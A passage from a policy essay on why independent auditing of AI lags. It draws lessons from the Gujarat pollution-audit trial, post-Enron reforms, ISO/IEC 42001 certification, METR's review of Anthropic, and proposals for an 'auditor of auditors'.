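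To see how honestly auditors had reported under the old rules, the engineers also repeated readings at plants where those rules still applied. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

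Under the new rules, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Better auditors joining the scheme doesn't fully explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

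Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. They expect the changes to depend on one another. Random assignment without repeat readings would leave room for bribes, for instance, and repeat readings without random assignment would still let a lenient auditor win more clients. Copying only the flat fee might therefore have no effect.

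The United States took a less radical approach after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. In 2002, Congress passed a law that created a board to oversee public companies' auditors and limited the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt that. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but auditors now also have to worry about the board. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

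AI auditing mostly follows the old Gujarat arrangement, in which companies choose and pay their own auditors, both under the Illinois law and in the market for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Even evaluators who take no fee, such as METR, depend on the AI company for access. Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors. They also propose a waiting period for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit firms.

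How auditors are paid probably explains the quality of audits better than their number. Gujarat had hundreds of audits a year, but most were poor evidence. In New York City, the larger problem was that few employers published an audit at all. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can resist financial pressure, but METR is supported by donors, and it would be unwise to design a system that relies on auditors having that kind of support.

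### Plenty of tests, little access

A final explanation, which much of the evidence supports, is that nobody yet has the methods, standards or people to check AI properly. The EU's standards are late, Illinois asks auditors to follow standards that don't exist for frontier AI, and a few hundred specialists do most of the work on frontier models. But this explanation understates how many tools there are for measuring AI.

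Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 435 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 people who do such work for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. The tools range from checklists to software that measures how well a model performs. They counted 194 tools for setting standards and 126 for analysing performance, but only 13 that let companies give auditors controlled access to data or models. Another 14 help people campaign over audit results, and two help auditors communicate them.

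Having only two specialised tools for communication isn't necessarily a shortage, because an auditor can publish a report with an ordinary word processor. The 194 tools for standards aren't all usable standards either. Many are statements of principle, and only about 8% include any code or data. Still, the interviews, like the counts, suggest that access and consequences are scarcer than tests.

One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually let in "the people who are willing to say nice things". Others said they had to explain in advance what they wanted to investigate, which gives a company time to prepare. Researchers who collect data without permission take a legal risk. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. It initially suggested that an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission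 required this, but backed away from that claim after the Commission called it inaccurate.

But inside access isn't always better. A journalist in the study called it a potential trap, because a company can control what it shows the people it lets in, and preferred to analyse what a system does to the public. The crash researchers took a similar approach with Waymo. This approach works for cars on public streets, but an outsider can't watch a hiring tool reject someone or a company's staff ignore a safety warning.

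Auditors also face problems that a better benchmark wouldn't solve. Some of their work is tedious and takes time. A government auditor said that 90% of the job was working out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed to help with this. They also cite an earlier survey in which more than 65% of AI auditors said the audited organisation had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

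The certificate market is the best evidence that missing expertise only partly explains the lag. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers have most of what frontier auditors lack, yet their certificates don't show whether the product works. They are reasonably well equipped for the assessment ISO asks them to do. But Waymo's record would be of little use as evidence if researchers had no agreed way to count crashes or miles. Good methods seem necessary for useful evidence, but a large audit market can develop without them.

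### The case for waiting

The lag may be sensible, at least for some kinds of AI, though all of these explanations treat it as a failure. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had settled the criteria (NTIA, *AI System Evaluations*, 2024). The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative policy group, preferred voluntary codes and industry standards to regulation.

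A premature audit can waste money, and it may also fix the wrong measurement in law, after which companies will optimise for that measurement and resist changing it. It also takes the few people who understand the systems away from making them safer. If three of a company's ten safety researchers spend the year preparing documents for an inexperienced auditor, the product may end up less safe even if the report looks good.

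AI also changes faster than most things people write standards for. Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then became able to interpret and generate images. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began to chain many runs of a language model together to pursue multi-step plans. This created a new danger without any change to the model itself, and an audit that treated the model as only a text generator would have missed it.

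This is a strong argument against a single mandatory score for trustworthiness, but a weak one against checking facts. An auditor can find out how many experts reviewed a weapons test, whether a company gave evaluators the weeks it promised, or who can copy its model weights without a mature science of evaluation. NTIA takes roughly this position, saying that the scope of an audit should depend on the risk, the sector, the maturity of the methods and the resources available. At a minimum, it wants audits to be able to check claims about performance, limitations and governance controls. It recommends requiring audits for designated high-risk systems where regulators have the authority.

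Waiting also leaves users at risk, a point its defenders tend to leave out. Developers won't stop releasing models while auditors improve their methods. The case for delay would be much stronger if deployment were delayed too.

### Audits that reassure without good reason

Other critics think that more audits would make things worse because nobody enforces the findings. They call the result "audit-washing", where a company uses a weak audit to make a system look better than it is. NTIA quotes a warning from the software organisation Mozilla that outsiders can trust audits only when auditors have enough independence and access, and the right incentives.

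The lemons example shows how much damage a weak audit can do. Suppose every sound product passes, and so do 80% of the imitations. A certified product then has a 56% chance of being sound, barely better than the 50% chance without an audit, and is worth about 73 on average. A buyer who understands this loses nothing, but one who trusts the certificate and pays 100 loses an average of about 27 per purchase. That buyer may also stop making the checks that would have caught the imitation.

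New York City's law and the Delve allegations both give reason to worry about this. The Belfer Center study raises a different concern. It found few publicly documented fixes, yet someone who reads that outsiders have tested a model may assume that the company acted on the findings.

The Gujarat case suggests that penalizing audited companies for bad results isn't enough to make audits reliable. In the year before the trial, the state's regulator had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10% of the plants. Auditors still filed false reports, because their clients wanted them and hardly anybody checked. Tougher penalties for a bad result can even increase the pressure on auditors, since a plant facing closure values a friendly auditor more than a plant facing a small fine does.

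Some audits are useful even without enforcement, though. METR's report on Anthropic imposed no penalty, but outsiders learned something from it. A modest report that states its gaps is hard to mistake for a certificate of safety. That mistake is most likely when the result is a logo or a passing grade, because few people will look up how the company earned it.

### Who has to prove what

People who want governments to stop the race to superintelligence raise the most fundamental objection, which is that outside evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A company builds a system that many experts think could be catastrophic, and a small nonprofit then has a few weeks to find something wrong. If it finds nothing, the release goes ahead.

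Failing to find a danger in a few weeks is poor evidence that none exists. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't declare any system safe based on its tests. Other industries put the burden of proof on the producer. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. On this view, a developer that can't make a convincing case for safety should stop, even if no evaluator has shown that its model is dangerous. Critics add that evaluators may delay such a rule by absorbing money and talented people that could go into campaigning for laws, and by making unregulated companies look supervised.

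Defenders of evaluation reply that a licensing regime would need people who can test models and judge safety arguments. If no such people exist when a legislature acts, the legislature will have to rely on the companies or write a law that nobody can enforce. This is a persuasive argument that evaluators are needed, but it doesn't answer the complaint about what happens before a law passes.

Evaluation can put the burden of proof on the developer. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case for very low risk, and it didn't need to prove that the company's models were dangerous to reach that finding. If a regulator could have held back the models on that basis, the burden would have been on Anthropic, but as things stood, the company could carry on.

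Putting the burden of proof on vendors doesn't guarantee a good judge of the evidence either. The EU requires vendors of high-risk systems to show that they comply before selling them, as these critics want. But vendors of hiring software decide for themselves whether their evidence is good enough, so they can always approve their own systems.

Some claims are impossible to prove to a high standard. By the calculation used for driverless cars, a company would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that its models cause one less than once in 10,000 years. A strict burden of proof would therefore amount to a ban unless regulators accepted arguments, tests and expert judgement in place of a track record. Some of the critics would welcome a ban. Others would have to decide how much doubt to accept, which auditors can't do today.

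### Someone to audit the auditors

Several of these objections lead to the same proposal, to supervise the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body set up after Enron. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. It would otherwise work like a private organisation, in the hope of keeping up with the industry. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published reviews of audit quality.

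Manheim and colleagues propose AI audit standards boards, which would put more emphasis on keeping audit methods up to date, because they think any fixed list of tests will become obsolete. A permanent board could change what auditors look for as models change, examine whether a company's culture encourages staff to report problems, and keep consulting the people AI affects. They accept that standards bodies in other industries have sometimes come under the influence of the companies they were meant to restrain. An AI board would face the same danger, and it would have to recruit from a field where many experts have worked for AI companies or want to.

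Neither proposal necessarily changes who pays the auditor. The Gujarat results suggest that a supervisor should at least repeat some of the auditors' work without warning. This needn't be expensive. If ten frontier developers each had a $1 million audit every year, repeating a fifth of the work would cost about $2 million a year in total, assuming costs rise in proportion. The New York State Comptroller did something similar on a small scale when it rechecked published hiring audits that the city had already reviewed.

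Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas only a handful of organisations could assess frontier AI, and some of them already work with several developers. Choosing at random among three assessors offers little protection if one of them has just advised the company. A central fund to pay assessors would be easier to set up, since even a small industry can pay into a common account.

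A supervisor also can't decide what counts as safe enough. In Gujarat, the engineers could compare an auditor's reading with their own and check both against a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. A supervisor for AI could repeat a test of a model and find that the auditor had reported the score honestly, but would still have no limit to compare it with.
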